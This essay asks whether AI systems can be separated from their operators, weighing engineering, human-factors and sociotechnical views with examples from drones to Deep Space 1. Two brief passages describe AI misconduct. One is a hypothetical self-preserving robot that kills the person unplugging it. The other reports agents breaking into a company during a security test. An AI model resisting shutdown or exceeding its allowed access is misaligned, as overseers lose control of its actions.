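# Whether an intelligent system can be separated from its human operators and the larger system around it

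## What it means for an intelligent system to be separate

The separability of intelligent systems is a problem in systems engineering and the philosophy of technology. It concerns whether a machine that perceives, reasons and acts can work apart from the people who operate it and the equipment, organisations and infrastructure around it. Some engineers, philosophers and social scientists think it cannot, and conclude that "fully autonomous" machine intelligence is a mistaken idea. Others reply that a machine can depend on people and still act on its own, or that other machines could one day replace those people. The claim that such systems cannot be separated has no single founding text, and different authors hold different parts of it.

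Suppose a software company starts an AI agent one evening and tells it to find and repair the faults in a billing program. An AI agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps toward a goal. The engineer who typed the instructions goes home. The agent runs in a data centre overnight, reading code, editing it and running tests, and nobody looks at the work until morning. It still depends on people and on the systems around it. It runs on electricity from the grid and on chips that a factory made and technicians installed. Its model learned from training data, much of it text that people wrote. The engineer's instructions determine what counts as a repair. Someone, perhaps a technician on call, can also shut the agent down, even if nobody does so that night.

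These dependencies differ in timing. The agent needs electricity at every moment, but its training ended months earlier, and the person who can stop it may never act. Much of the dispute is about whether all these dependencies count equally against the agent being separate.

Systems engineers have a vocabulary for such cases. *Introduction to Systems Engineering Fundamentals*, by Adcock, Wells and colleagues, cites the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy's definition of a system as a set of elements in interaction. In practice, a system is a set of interacting parts that someone treats as one thing for some purpose. Its environment is everything outside it that affects it or that it affects. The boundary separates the system from its environment, and an interface is a channel through which influence, matter or energy crosses that boundary. A supersystem is a larger system that contains the system.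 If the boundary encloses the agent's software and the server it runs on, the interfaces include the power cable and the network connection, and the supersystems include the data centre, the company and the economy.

Adcock, Wells and colleagues, in *Engineered System Context*, divide the surroundings more finely. The narrower system is the one that directly concerns an observer, and the wider system around it includes everything needed to understand how the narrower one behaves. The environment outside the wider system exchanges material, energy or information with it. Some versions add a "meta-system", which sits outside the wider system and directly controls it. The engineer in the example could be modelled either as an element of the wider system, one of the things that make the agent work, or as a meta-system that governs the agent from outside.

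### The claim in four steps

The case against full autonomy is easiest to examine as a chain:

1. Every system has an interface with a larger system.
2. The larger system always contains human operators.
3. So the system cannot be separated from those operators.
4. So full autonomy is impossible.

Step 1 is close to a truism. Adcock and colleagues cite Arthur Koestler's idea that everything is an organised whole and also part of at least one greater whole. Engineers talk about closed systems, which lie wholly inside their own boundary, but they use the idea for abstract systems and theoretical descriptions. Any physical machine takes in energy and gives off heat, but so does a bacterium, which has no operator. Step 1 therefore doesn't support step 2.

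Step 2 is a factual claim about machines, and the word "always" makes it a strong one. Supporting it would require a survey of machines in use today and an argument about what machines could ever do. A definition cannot replace either. The International Council on Systems Engineering lists people among the elements of a system, beside hardware, software and facilities, but engineers who adopt that list agree only to count people as elements where people are present. Adcock and colleagues are more guarded, writing that engineered systems "may include human operators". When they describe what a service needs, they mention "people (or intelligent software agents)", which allows that software could fill a place that a person fills now.

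Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2, because a thing can belong to a larger whole and still be separated from it. In an example from Adcock and colleagues, a car and a driver together contribute to a transport service. When the driver gets out, the car is still a car, though it may not go anywhere. Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, borrows a test from physiology. A physiologist can take some organs out of the body, work on them and put them back without killing it, but removing the brain could kill it. In the same way, engineers can design and evaluate some parts of an aviation system in isolation but must study others in place. On this account, separability varies from part to part, so one has to check each case. Boy's test covers only whether the whole survives the loss of a part. The dispute about machines is mostly about whether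 the part can survive without the whole, and a removed kidney does badly by that measure even when the patient does well.

The engineering paper *The Nature of Systems*, by Anway, McGoey and colleagues, appears to directly support step 3 when it states that systems "cannot be separated from their environment". It also states that all systems have a boundary, and that the boundary of a designed or physical system is clear. Both statements can be true if "cannot be separated" means that a system and its environment constantly exchange things across the boundary. The paper cites Alexander Bogdanov for a stronger version, in which a system and its environment shape each other as both change. But a system can need an environment without needing any particular thing in it, just as a fish needs water but not any particular pond. A defender of step 3 has to show that machines need operators in the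 way that fish need water, and general systems theory does not contain that result.

Step 4 depends on the meaning of autonomy, about which the authorities disagree. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a German institute for research on digital transformation, lists several definitions. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system can modify its goal or its intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. The German engineering academy acatech requires only that the system reach a predetermined goal, adapting to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. The US standards institute NIST, in a framework for unmanned vehicles, names the human operator in its definition as a possible source of the system's goals, so a vehicle can have an operator and still be autonomous.

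The overnight agent plausibly meets acatech's definition. It meets the ISO definition only if it can drop the billing program and take up other work without anyone overseeing the change. None of these definitions excludes a machine because it draws power from the grid. Anyone who defends step 4 must therefore argue for a stricter definition, under which an autonomous system cannot depend on people at all, and few human beings would meet it.

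### Three roles of the operator

The word "operator" can cover three roles. A maker designs, builds or trains the system. A maintainer keeps it working, replaces failed chips and looks after the power and cooling. A person currently in control directs the system, supervises it or can stop it while it runs. In the overnight case, these are different people in different places, and some finished their work long before that evening.

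Official definitions of "operator" combine different roles. NIST's *operator* entry, in its computer security glossary, defines an operator as an individual or organisation that performs the operations of a system. A second definition there, for systems that manage cryptographic keys, says the operator starts the system, monitors its performance and makes backups, which is partly control and partly upkeep. The European Union's AI Act defines the term much more broadly. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, operators include the provider of an AI system, the manufacturer of a product, the deployer who uses the system, the importer and the distributor. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the term is this broad so that legislators can set common provisions for all of these parties while still giving each its own duties.

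Under the Act, any AI system that a company sells in Europe has an operator, because the seller counts as one, even if nobody could switch the system off. This definition makes step 2 nearly certain for such products but useless for step 3, since an operator such as an importer may have no contact with the system after the sale. It is safest to use "operator" only for the person currently in control, and to call makers and maintainers "makers" and "maintainers".

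On that narrow reading, step 2 is open to doubt. Practically every machine so far has had a maker, and most machines that last have maintainers, but far fewer have a person in control at every moment. bidt mentions fire alarms and airbags, which have long acted without human control.

The narrow role also changes over time without disappearing. Boy traces how the technical crew on transoceanic flights shrank from five people to two as new equipment replaced the radio navigator in the 1950s, the navigator in the 1970s and the flight engineer in the 1980s. The remaining pilots' job also changed, from controlling the aircraft's path to managing the systems that controlled it. Counting operators would show the three departures but not the change in the pilots' job, which matters just as much to how far the machine acts by itself.

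### Four senses of separation

A system is causally separate from its operators when nothing they do affects it and it needs nothing from them. This separation comes in degrees and depends on the span of time. An agent working overnight would carry on until morning if its engineer vanished at midnight, but it would eventually stop if every technician and power-station worker vanished.

Separation in description is much easier to achieve. A system is separate in this sense when someone can describe and explain it well enough for their purpose without mentioning its operators. Adcock and colleagues call the boundary "ultimately the choice of the observer", and course material from the Open University treats every decision about what falls inside a system as a design decision. A programmer who debugs the agent can draw the line around the code, while an investigator who wants to know why it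 deleted customer records can draw it around the company, and both may be right. As a practical rule, Adcock and colleagues suggest choosing the boundary according to what one can change and what must stay fixed. Formal tests, based on how strongly the parts interact or on statistical independence, may show that some lines are better than others, but being able to draw a line around a machine proves little about its independence.

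A system is separate in control when nobody outside it directs it or can stop it. Control can shift from one part of a larger system to another while the parts stay causally linked. Boy's example is the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which warns pilots of converging traffic and advises them to climb or descend. Air traffic controllers used to issue those instructions. Installing the equipment shifted authority from the ground to the aircraft and from people to a machine, although controllers, pilots and equipment all remained parts of one airspace.

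Separation in responsibility would mean that no person is responsible for what the system does. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) rejects this for machines, arguing that only people bear responsibility for consequences and only people decide how much authority to delegate. People can therefore remain responsible for a system they no longer control. bidt describes how this might work for machine learning, where even the developers do not always know exactly what a system has learned. If the system then causes harm, the negligence may lie in the decision to put it on the market without adequate grounds for thinking it dependable. Whoever made that decision could be at fault even if they had no means of intervening when the harm occurred.

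At three in the morning, the agent is separate in description but not in causes or responsibility. It is partly separate in control, because nobody is directing it but somebody could stop it. Evidence about one of these senses is not evidence about the others. For example, the electricity bill shows that the agent depends causally on the power company. It shows control only if someone at the company could use the supply to steer or stop this particular agent, and knew enough to want to.

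### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw and colleagues find two senses of "autonomy" in everyday usage. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in the phrase "autonomous region". Neither implies the other. Bradshaw and colleagues call it over-trust when a machine is free to act in a situation beyond its abilities, and under-reliance when its owners do not let it use abilities it has. A machine low in both qualities is a burden on its operators, while people often cannot follow what a machine high in both is doing. Fong (2018), in the NASA presentation *Autonomous Systems*, requires a system to be self-directed to achieve goals and self-sufficient to operate independently.

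Bradshaw and colleagues grant a household thermostat "an admirable degree" of both, as long as it stays calibrated and is judged by its own small task. The same device would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica, so a position on either scale means little unless the task is specified. Fong would probably classify the thermostat differently, since he counts a device that follows pre-planned instructions as automated, not self-directed. The two views are closer than they seem, because the thermostat switches the heating on by itself but people set the target temperature.

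The early Mars rovers were less self-directed than their abilities warranted. NASA did not fully trust them and feared the consequences of a failure, so a large team of engineers managed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues cite this as an example of under-reliance. The later rover Curiosity can drive from point to point using onboard stereo vision and path planning, as Fong notes, so it is more self-directed in driving. Rovers also need a good deal of self-sufficiency because no technician can reach them.

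The AI agent in the data centre is almost the reverse. It is fairly self-directed, since it can choose which files to open and what to change within the limits of its instructions and permissions. Its self-sufficiency is harder to rate because the term covers both doing a task without help and keeping oneself going. The agent may be very good at repairing code, but it cannot generate electricity or replace a burnt-out chip, so it ranks far below the rover in upkeep. The thermostat does not supply its own current either, which suggests that Bradshaw and colleagues were thinking of competence at the task when they praised it. Calling the agent "fully autonomous" will therefore seem absurd to someone who thinks first of upkeep, but may seem only slightly exaggerated to someone who thinks first of the task.

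Three views recur in the literature. According to the joint-work view, held by Bradshaw and colleagues and by a 2012 task force of the US Defense Science Board, autonomy belongs to people and machines working together and is not a property of the machine in the way that weight is. According to the sociotechnical view, an AI system includes the people who build and run it, and the rules and organisations they work under. According to the compatibility view, machines depend on people for power, chips and training data but can still act on their own. Proponents of these views disagree about where the system's boundary belongs, whether dependence on people diminishes autonomy, and whether the surrounding system must contain people or merely contains them at present.

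## The view that autonomy belongs to people and machines together

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, often object to calling a machine autonomous by itself. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), written by a task force advising the US Secretary of Defense, is an official statement of their case. The task force says that all autonomous systems "are supervised by human operators at some level". It defines autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, within programmed boundaries, self-governing, and wants designers to stop treating it as an intrinsic property of a vehicle. On this account, a drone that finds its own way to a target is autonomous in navigation because somebody has delegated navigation to it.

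The task force supports this with Herbert Simon's principle of bounded rationality. What a program can do depends on its information, its computing time and the limits of its algorithms, and the task force infers that the designers determine how independent the vehicle is. This inference is weaker than it looks, because Simon developed the principle for human decision-makers, who also run short of information and time, and nobody concludes from those limits that a designer determines how independent people are.

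The Defense Science Board found that the armed forces were underusing proven automated functions, such as automatic take-off and landing or an automatic return to base when the radio link fails. It partly blamed a popular picture of computers making independent decisions and taking "uncontrolled action". The statement that people supervise every system was partly meant to reassure commanders who had that picture in mind.

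### Levels of autonomy and their replacement

Engineers often rank machines by levels of autonomy, from complete human control at the bottom to complete machine control at the top. Many of the military's scales go back to a taxonomy that the engineer Thomas Sheridan developed in early work for NASA. Sheridan meant his levels to describe how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment in a mission, but military planners later treated them as successive goals for development.

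The Defense Science Board recommends abandoning levels of autonomy. A mission consists of many functions, some of them running at the same time, and people and computers can divide each one differently. A drone may hold its course by itself while one person aims the camera and another decides whether to fire, so no single level describes the aircraft. Programmes that aim for the next level also concentrate on the machine and neglect the displays and controls its crew needs, so the services add staff to fill the gaps. Bradshaw and colleagues, responding to the report, add that the levels do not form a reliable order. A machine can be low in self-sufficiency but high in self-directedness, and it is often unclear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale.

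In place of levels, the task force proposes looking at a design from three angles. One is who decides. The operator of a vehicle steers it and points its sensors, a team leader plans and replans the mission, and a commander judges the wider situation, and a computer could take or share work at any of these ranks. Another is the phase of the mission. Software might plan the route before take-off, a person might step in when the target changes, and software might land the aircraft. The last is the cost to the whole system, which the task force breaks down into five trade-offs:

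| Trade-off | What added autonomy can bring | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal performance against resilience | More precise results in well-understood situations | The system becomes brittle and fails when surprised |
| Efficiency against thoroughness | Better use of computing power | The system sticks to a plan that no longer fits |
| Central against distributed control | Decisions at the right rank | Coordination becomes expensive |
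| Local against global view | A balance between detail and area covered | Too much data, and slower decisions |
| Short-term against long-term goals | Trust, because delegation fits the mission's priorities | Collaboration breaks down |

The framework is more exact than a ladder because it requires a designer to specify which decisions the machine makes and when. It still allows the designer to give every decision to the computer, but this is one possible allocation among others, and the designer would have to judge it by its drawbacks.

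### The crew of an unmanned aircraft

The Defense Science Board draws many of its examples from the Predator and other remotely piloted aircraft that the US flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. A combat air patrol is a round-the-clock orbit over one area, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one. The Air Force was flying about 57 patrols at the time, which would take nearly 9,700 people at that rate.

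About a third of the staff worked on turning sensor data into useful intelligence. The task force also reports 19 analysts per orbit. The two figures are consistent if 19 analysts were on duty at once, since three eight-hour shifts of 19 make 57 people, about a third of the staff of 170.

Many of the aircraft were still prototypes when they reached the war zones. They had been built to be operated remotely, and their developers had given little thought to which decisions a computer could take over. Planners had expected 20 orbits for reconnaissance and finding targets, but demand rose to 85, running 24 hours a day. The Predator's extra data raised the number of analysts needed by 30 per cent, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. The task force projected that the wide-area sensors then arriving would require up to 2,000 analysts per orbit, about a hundred times the existing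 number, if the methods of analysis stayed the same.

These figures show how large an organisation an uncrewed aircraft can need. They are weaker evidence that autonomy creates work, because these aircraft had little autonomy. Air Force crews flew them by satellite link from as far as 7,000 miles away. The Defense Science Board itself expected more autonomy to reduce the staff. It thought one operator could manage several aircraft if computers handled navigation, take-off and landing, and that automating take-off and landing alone could cut the Predator's operating costs by 30 per cent. It wanted a person to keep critical decisions such as the release of weapons. Many of the 170 were also analysts or maintainers, who did not control the aircraft. The analysts are the best evidence for the task force's larger point, because aircraft that could watch for longer left people with far more to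 look at.

### The substitution myth

The task force warned planners about the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work. Bradshaw and colleagues trace it to early human-factors research, when researchers listed the strengths of people and machines and assigned each task to whichever did it better. Later researchers proposed software that would reassign tasks between people and machines as circumstances changed. Both approaches assume that work can be divided into independent tasks. In complex work, people and machines share many functions, so automating one subtask changes what everyone else has to do and whom they have to keep informed.

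A household robot, for example, may do a chore by itself, but its owner now has to set the goal, check on progress and intervene when something goes wrong. Bradshaw and colleagues describe similar trade-offs in larger systems. Designers promise that operators will need less knowledge, but operators need new knowledge and may lose the context for a decision because the automation has kept them out of the work. Designers also promise fewer errors, but new errors appear in the coordination between people and machines. The problem is worst with what Woods calls "strong silent automation", which is powerful but does not show users what it is doing or what it will do next.

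The substitution myth is related to two others about where autonomy is located. The first treats autonomy as a component that engineers can install. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that "autonomy" is an idealised description of how a machine, its work and the situation interact, and that the same software can do very well in the conditions it was built for and fail badly just outside them. The second myth is that a highly capable performer works alone. Even a member of the Navy Seals, who seems like a model of independence, relies on his team to do things he could not do by himself, and the team depends on the wider Navy mission and on other units nearby. The example supports the view that capable performers are interdependent, but it also shows that people commonly call such performers autonomous.

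Automation can make a task more efficient without reducing the work people have to do. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel named this the law of stretched systems, under which whoever runs a system uses any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. The rise from 20 planned drone orbits to 85 fits this pattern. But the law describes how employers and commanders behave, and they can also use an improvement to cut staff, as happened when new equipment replaced some crew members on transoceanic flights. Bradshaw and colleagues concede that minimising human involvement can make sense for some factory jobs, and they call full autonomy "barely possible" rather than impossible.

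### What is left for the operator

Nearly thirty years before the task force reported, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described what happens to the operator who remains after automation. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew mainly on chemical and other process plants, with some examples from flight decks. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates every task that can be automated and leaves the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

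Automation makes both jobs harder. Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner and make the process oscillate around its target. Operators are also likely to have to take over when something is already wrong and unusual skill is needed. They also need time to learn the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas an operator who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

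Watching is no easier, since experiments on vigilance showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. They can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator faces what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", because they have no sound basis for judging which of its decisions to accept.

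Her remedies include a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields that rely on complex technology to look for the ironies that had persisted.

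Bainbridge predicts that there will "always be a substantial human involvement" with automated systems, but her reasons are economic and political. Automating some modes of operation may cost more than the product is worth, and the public may refuse to accept dangerous systems without people in them. Costs and public attitudes can both change. She also accepts that people cannot usefully respond to failures that unfold within seconds. Such failures need a reliable automatic response, and she argues that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her argument shows that a person makes a poor backup for a machine that rarely fails. A designer could respond by giving the operator more of the real work, as she hoped, or by finding a way to remove the operator.

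### The joint system and the historical record

In 1983, Hollnagel and Woods proposed that a person and a computer working together could form a single cognitive system that perceives, reasons and decides. They developed the idea in two books on "joint cognitive systems" (2005 and 2006), which Bade reviewed together in *Cognitive systems* (2008). Researchers who follow them study how well the person and computer together handle the demands of their work and adapt to surprises. These researchers see little point in comparing lists of human and machine strengths, because performance depends on how the two work together.

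The Defense Science Board adopts the idea, calling all autonomous systems "joint human-machine cognitive systems". Its report also cites Woods's work several times, and Woods co-wrote the seven-myths article, which praises the report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

The joint system is a good unit of study for anyone who wants to prevent accidents in a cockpit or a control room. But if a researcher draws the system's boundary around the crew and the equipment, the system includes people by definition. *Design of joint systems* draws the boundary wider still, treating people and technology as a functional unity and including the environment in the joint system too. With a boundary that wide, the claim that autonomy belongs to the joint system could hardly be false, and we would learn little from it about any particular machine.

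David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, offers evidence that does not depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he rejects three beliefs about robots: that technology advances from direct human control through remote control to full autonomy, that machines replace human jobs one for one, and that robots can operate entirely on their own. He prefers to ask where the people are, who they are, what they are doing, and when.

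The Apollo programme is one of Mindell's main examples. Planners originally expected fully automated flights with the astronauts as passive passengers, according to CIO's *Cars should never be fully driverless, MIT prof says*. In a talk that VoiceTube transcribed, Mindell recalls engineers who imagined a computer with two buttons, one to go to the moon and one to come home. The finished spacecraft had a carefully designed mix of instruments and controls, and the astronauts handled many critical functions. Mindell says engineers repeatedly add human controls at critical moments when systems leave the laboratory. He uses this pattern to dispute the political scientist Peter Singer's claim that policymakers and the technology itself were pushing people out of the loop. Mindell sees no evidence that technology naturally moves that way and thinks people are becoming more closely involved with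 their machines.

Mindell bases his argument on 40 years of examples. "I'm not arguing this from first principles," he says in an Engineers Ireland article. Such examples can show that engineers have often been too optimistic about removing people, but not that the next attempt will fail, and his prediction that driverless cars would go the same way can be tested on the road. In remarks to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which WBUR (2015) quoted, he calls full autonomy "an old idea" and collaboration under a human operator the real frontier, but he does not call full autonomy impossible. He adds that there is no natural kind of progress and that it is up to people to choose the kind they want. If so, some engineers may choose to build machines that run without an operator.

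### Remote Agent

NASA made a choice of that kind with Remote Agent, software that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities and diagnosed its faults. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that its designers meant it to run with people out of the loop, because signals to and from Earth take too long for controllers to respond to urgent problems or unexpected chances to do science. The software took command of the probe Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999, when, according to NASA, the craft was more than 60 million miles from Earth. At that distance, a radio message and its reply take more than ten minutes to travel.

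Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for nearly a day with "only general direction from the ground", according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), and handled a simulated instrument failure. Then the ion engine failed to shut down on schedule. The team on Earth noticed and found that the component that issued commands had stopped working, though other parts of the software were still running. A second experiment on 21 May completed the remaining objectives. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes the last simulated failure, in which a thruster stuck in the "off" position and the software switched to a different set of thrusters.

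Both sides can cite this episode. For almost a day nobody steered Deep Space 1 step by step, and the software handled simulated faults that controllers would normally have worked through. But people had set its goals and chosen those faults, and they caught the real fault when the software stopped issuing commands. The real fault shows why the team kept watching, but any prudent team would watch a test flight closely, so the episode is poor evidence of how much supervision a mature version of the software would have needed.

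Supporters of the joint-work view can also point to how NASA built and planned to use the software. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* describes it as automating "some of the tasks" of human mission operators, including generating and sequencing activities and recovering from failures. Its designers made several major extensions after they began working with ground operators. Route Fifty's *Software with the right stuff wins NASA awards* (1999) quotes its makers' claim that existing ground teams could run significantly more missions. This is the law of stretched systems again, with the same people doing more, but it also means fewer people for each spacecraft. JPL quotes the project's manager, Doug Bernard, who looked forward to missions that had recently seemed "too dependent on teams of Earth-bound controllers". If one team supervised a thousand probes, every probe would have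 human supervisors, but most of the time nobody would be paying attention to it.

### What counts as supervision

The phrase "at some level" can cover very different arrangements. If supervision means that somebody is watching and could step in, the claim is factual, and a machine out of contact with its operators could be a counterexample. The Defense Science Board describes a Navy research programme for large undersea vehicles that would operate and survive in coastal waters for more than 70 days "without human interaction". This was a plan, and one obstacle was that energy storage had to improve five- to tenfold. But the plan is coherent, and a vehicle that met its goals would have no operator in the narrow sense during that time. In the report's section on space systems, the task force describes autonomy as ranging "from limited to full", although it states elsewhere that no fully autonomous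 systems exist.

Someone could keep the claim true by counting the limits that designers write into the software as supervision. The undersea vehicle would then be supervised throughout, but so would a wind-up clock, because its maker decided in advance how it would run. The claim would be about makers rather than operators, and no designed machine could be a counterexample.

A better defence uses the task force's view of a mission as a series of phases. People choose where the vehicle goes, launch it, recover it and decide what its data mean, so the mission has operators even if the vehicle is alone for most of it. That is a sound reason to design the mission as joint work and to hold people responsible for it. But the vehicle still has no operator on the fortieth day, and its behaviour then shows whether it can act without one.

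### Evidence from older machines

Most of this evidence comes from process plants of the 1970s and early 1980s, a 1999 spacecraft and remotely piloted drones. Bradshaw and colleagues based part of their case on the limits of machines, writing in 2013 that even the brightest would remain limited in how generally they could reason, adapt and deal with people "for the foreseeable future". That part of their case has held up poorly. An AI agent in 2026 can take on a much wider range of tasks than a Predator's autopilot could. It can also answer questions about its work in ordinary language, so it need not be silent in Woods's sense, although its answers may be wrong.

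Other parts of the case depend on what people are like, so better machines do not weaken them. If a machine fails less often, the person watching it has less to notice and less practice at taking over, so Bainbridge's problem gets worse. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) restated the position for newer military equipment. They argue that operators of automated systems have new tasks instead of fewer, including monitoring the technology and coordinating with it, and need training to a high level of proficiency. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay by a software practitioner, applies Bainbridge's paper to office work that AI agents do while a person monitors them and may intervene.

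The engineer who left an agent repairing the billing program overnight faces a version of this problem in the morning. She has to judge changes she did not make, in code she may know less well each month because the agent now does most of the editing. Bainbridge's argument gives her good reason to keep writing some of the code herself. It does not show that the agent needed her during the night, or that a company willing to accept the risk must have someone read the agent's changes before using them.

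## The view that an AI system includes the people who build and run it

In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) argue that an AI system includes the people who design, launch, monitor and maintain it, and that leaving them out has misled both the public and AI researchers. Human-factors researchers also treat people and machines as one system, but they do so to help the work go well, whereas Johnson and Verdicchio are concerned with what AI is and who is responsible for it.

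Human-factors researchers and Johnson and Verdicchio count different people as part of the system. For the agent that repairs a billing program overnight, a human-factors researcher would study the engineer, her instructions and how she checks the work in the morning. Johnson and Verdicchio would add the managers who decided to launch the agent and whoever chose which research to fund, although none of them did anything that night. A human-factors researcher who draws the boundary too tightly may miss the cause of an accident, while Johnson and Verdicchio's concern is that doing so hides someone who is responsible.

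### From program to system

Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish a computational artefact from an AI system. A computational artefact is any made object that works by computation. The simplest is a program in a computer, which turns digital input into digital output. A thermostat adds a sensor, so it can respond to room temperature, and a robot adds moving parts. An AI system, in their sense, consists of an artefact together with human behaviour, social arrangements and the meaning people attach to what the artefact does.

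Johnson and Verdicchio, in *AI Anxiety*, write that AI, considered as lines of code, "does nothing that affects the world". It needs a physical computer, and the computer's operations have to mean something to people. A trading program, for example, can buy a share only through a stock exchange where people have installed it and accept its output as a bid. Dignum (2022), in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about algorithms, noting that no recipe has ever turned into an apple pie by itself.

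The trading example suits the argument because a bid exists only where people recognise bids. Johnson and Verdicchio make a similar point about money and about drone strikes, which count as acts of war because governments treat them that way. But a drone strike also destroys a building, whatever governments call it, and a furnace under software control will heat an empty house. A program and its hardware are enough to produce such physical effects at the time, though people had to build and install both.

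### Two meanings of autonomy

Johnson and Verdicchio accept that artefacts can be autonomous in a technical sense. They define an artefact as autonomous to the extent that it determines its course of action while running, in response to its surroundings and without human intervention. They imagine a software agent that uses criteria in its code to buy shares in the best company on the market. If two companies tie, one version of the agent asks its user to choose, while another picks the first alphabetically or generates a random number. The second version is more autonomous. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also runs without help, but it isn't autonomous in this sense because its programmer fixed every step in advance.

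By that definition the overnight agent is highly autonomous. Johnson and Verdicchio object to a meaning that the word "autonomous" carries over from its use for people. A person's autonomy is the capacity to decide, choose and act, and it makes people subject to moral rules. They think that when non-experts hear of an autonomous machine, they imagine something with free will and interests of its own, which no programming could restrain. They accuse the AI researcher Steve Omohundro of the same mistake. He described a chess-playing robot that kills the person trying to unplug it, out of a drive for self-protection. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that a robot could do this only if somebody had given it an arm or a gun, sensors that could detect a person, and software to control them.

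In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that "autonomous driving" should be called "automated driving" because people outside the system set its goals and rules. This test is so strict that most employees would not count as autonomous either, since other people set the goals and rules for their work.

Johnson and Verdicchio's reply to Omohundro is less convincing now than when they wrote it. They hold that programming and hardware limit what an artefact can do even when it learns, and they cite a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users but never learned a new kind of action, such as using internet banking. An AI agent in 2026, with a web browser and permission to run commands, can attempt internet banking and many other actions that no programmer listed. Such an agent still has limits, but they rule out far fewer actions, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents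 broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Johnson and Verdicchio could still ask who gave an agent its browser, and the answer would identify somebody responsible, but it would not make the agent's next action easier to predict. In *AI Anxiety*, they accept that AI without adequate limits can go out of human control, and that this is "already quite real" for certain systems.

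### Sociotechnical blindness

Johnson and Verdicchio call overlooking the people who build and run AI "sociotechnical blindness". It hides the decisions people make at every stage. Some choose which research to fund, what hardware to build and which parameters to write into a program. Later, others decide when the testing is adequate, where to install the artefact and who will watch it. Even describing a machine as "malicious" or "self-preserving" depends on people agreeing to use the words that way.

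They also trace a machine's goals back to people. If a robot got its goal from another machine, a person designed that machine, or designed the machine that designed it, and so on back to a human choice. This shows that every artificial goal originated with a person, but not that the person is part of the system now, any more than a grandparent takes part in everything a grandchild does. The designer's choice would also have to explain what the machine is currently doing, and it explains less as more machines and more learning come in between. Johnson and Verdicchio concede in *AI Anxiety* that human decisions will become more distant from a machine's operations as the technology develops.

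The idea works better as a rule for investigators. Johnson and Verdicchio adapt the saying "follow the money" into "follow the humans". When a bank blames its algorithm for refusing a loan, investigators following this rule would look for the people who chose the criteria and decided the program was ready. Rehak similarly thinks the word "agent" diverts attention from the companies and public authorities that program, buy and deploy these systems for their own purposes.

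### Hidden labour

Many of the people AI systems depend on are badly paid. Dignum draws on Kate Crawford's book *The Atlas of AI*, which follows the industry from the mines that supply its hardware to the workers who label its data. Dignum writes that a program can pick out cats in videos or cancer cells in scans only if enough people collect and classify data and maintain the system. Their work makes the system seem autonomous, which she considers misleading.

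Companies hire people to label data and write examples for training AI systems. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that about three dozen workers in Kenya had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, which used the labels to train a filter for ChatGPT. The workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported hiring about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank a language model's answers, in order to train the model to follow instructions.

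These workers helped make the model, and most of their work was over before the public used the product. Their contribution is a good reason to pay them properly and to doubt any company that claims its model learned everything by itself. It is weaker evidence that the finished model cannot be separated from them. A surgeon depends on years of teaching, but she can operate without her teachers present. The argument is stronger where the labour continues, as when raters check a service's output every day and the service would get worse if they stopped. Even then, a rater who scores answers after the system has produced them is maintaining the system, not directing it.

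### A superintelligence made of people

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, draws the boundary of an intelligent system much more widely. In a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on 19 November 2025, he argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can do things that no individual can. He sees AI as another way of mapping and extending human relationships. The Berkman Klein Center's abstract of the talk, *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025), calls the divide between social and technical systems misleading.

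According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Weyl thinks a system's intelligence depends more on whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by an internal logic than on whether it completes a task as a person would. One of his examples is *kaizen*, a system that Japanese industry adopted after the Second World War. Managers could not teach every factory worker everything about making a car, so they had to guess which information about the wider production process mattered most and share that. Workers could then use it to improve their own step.

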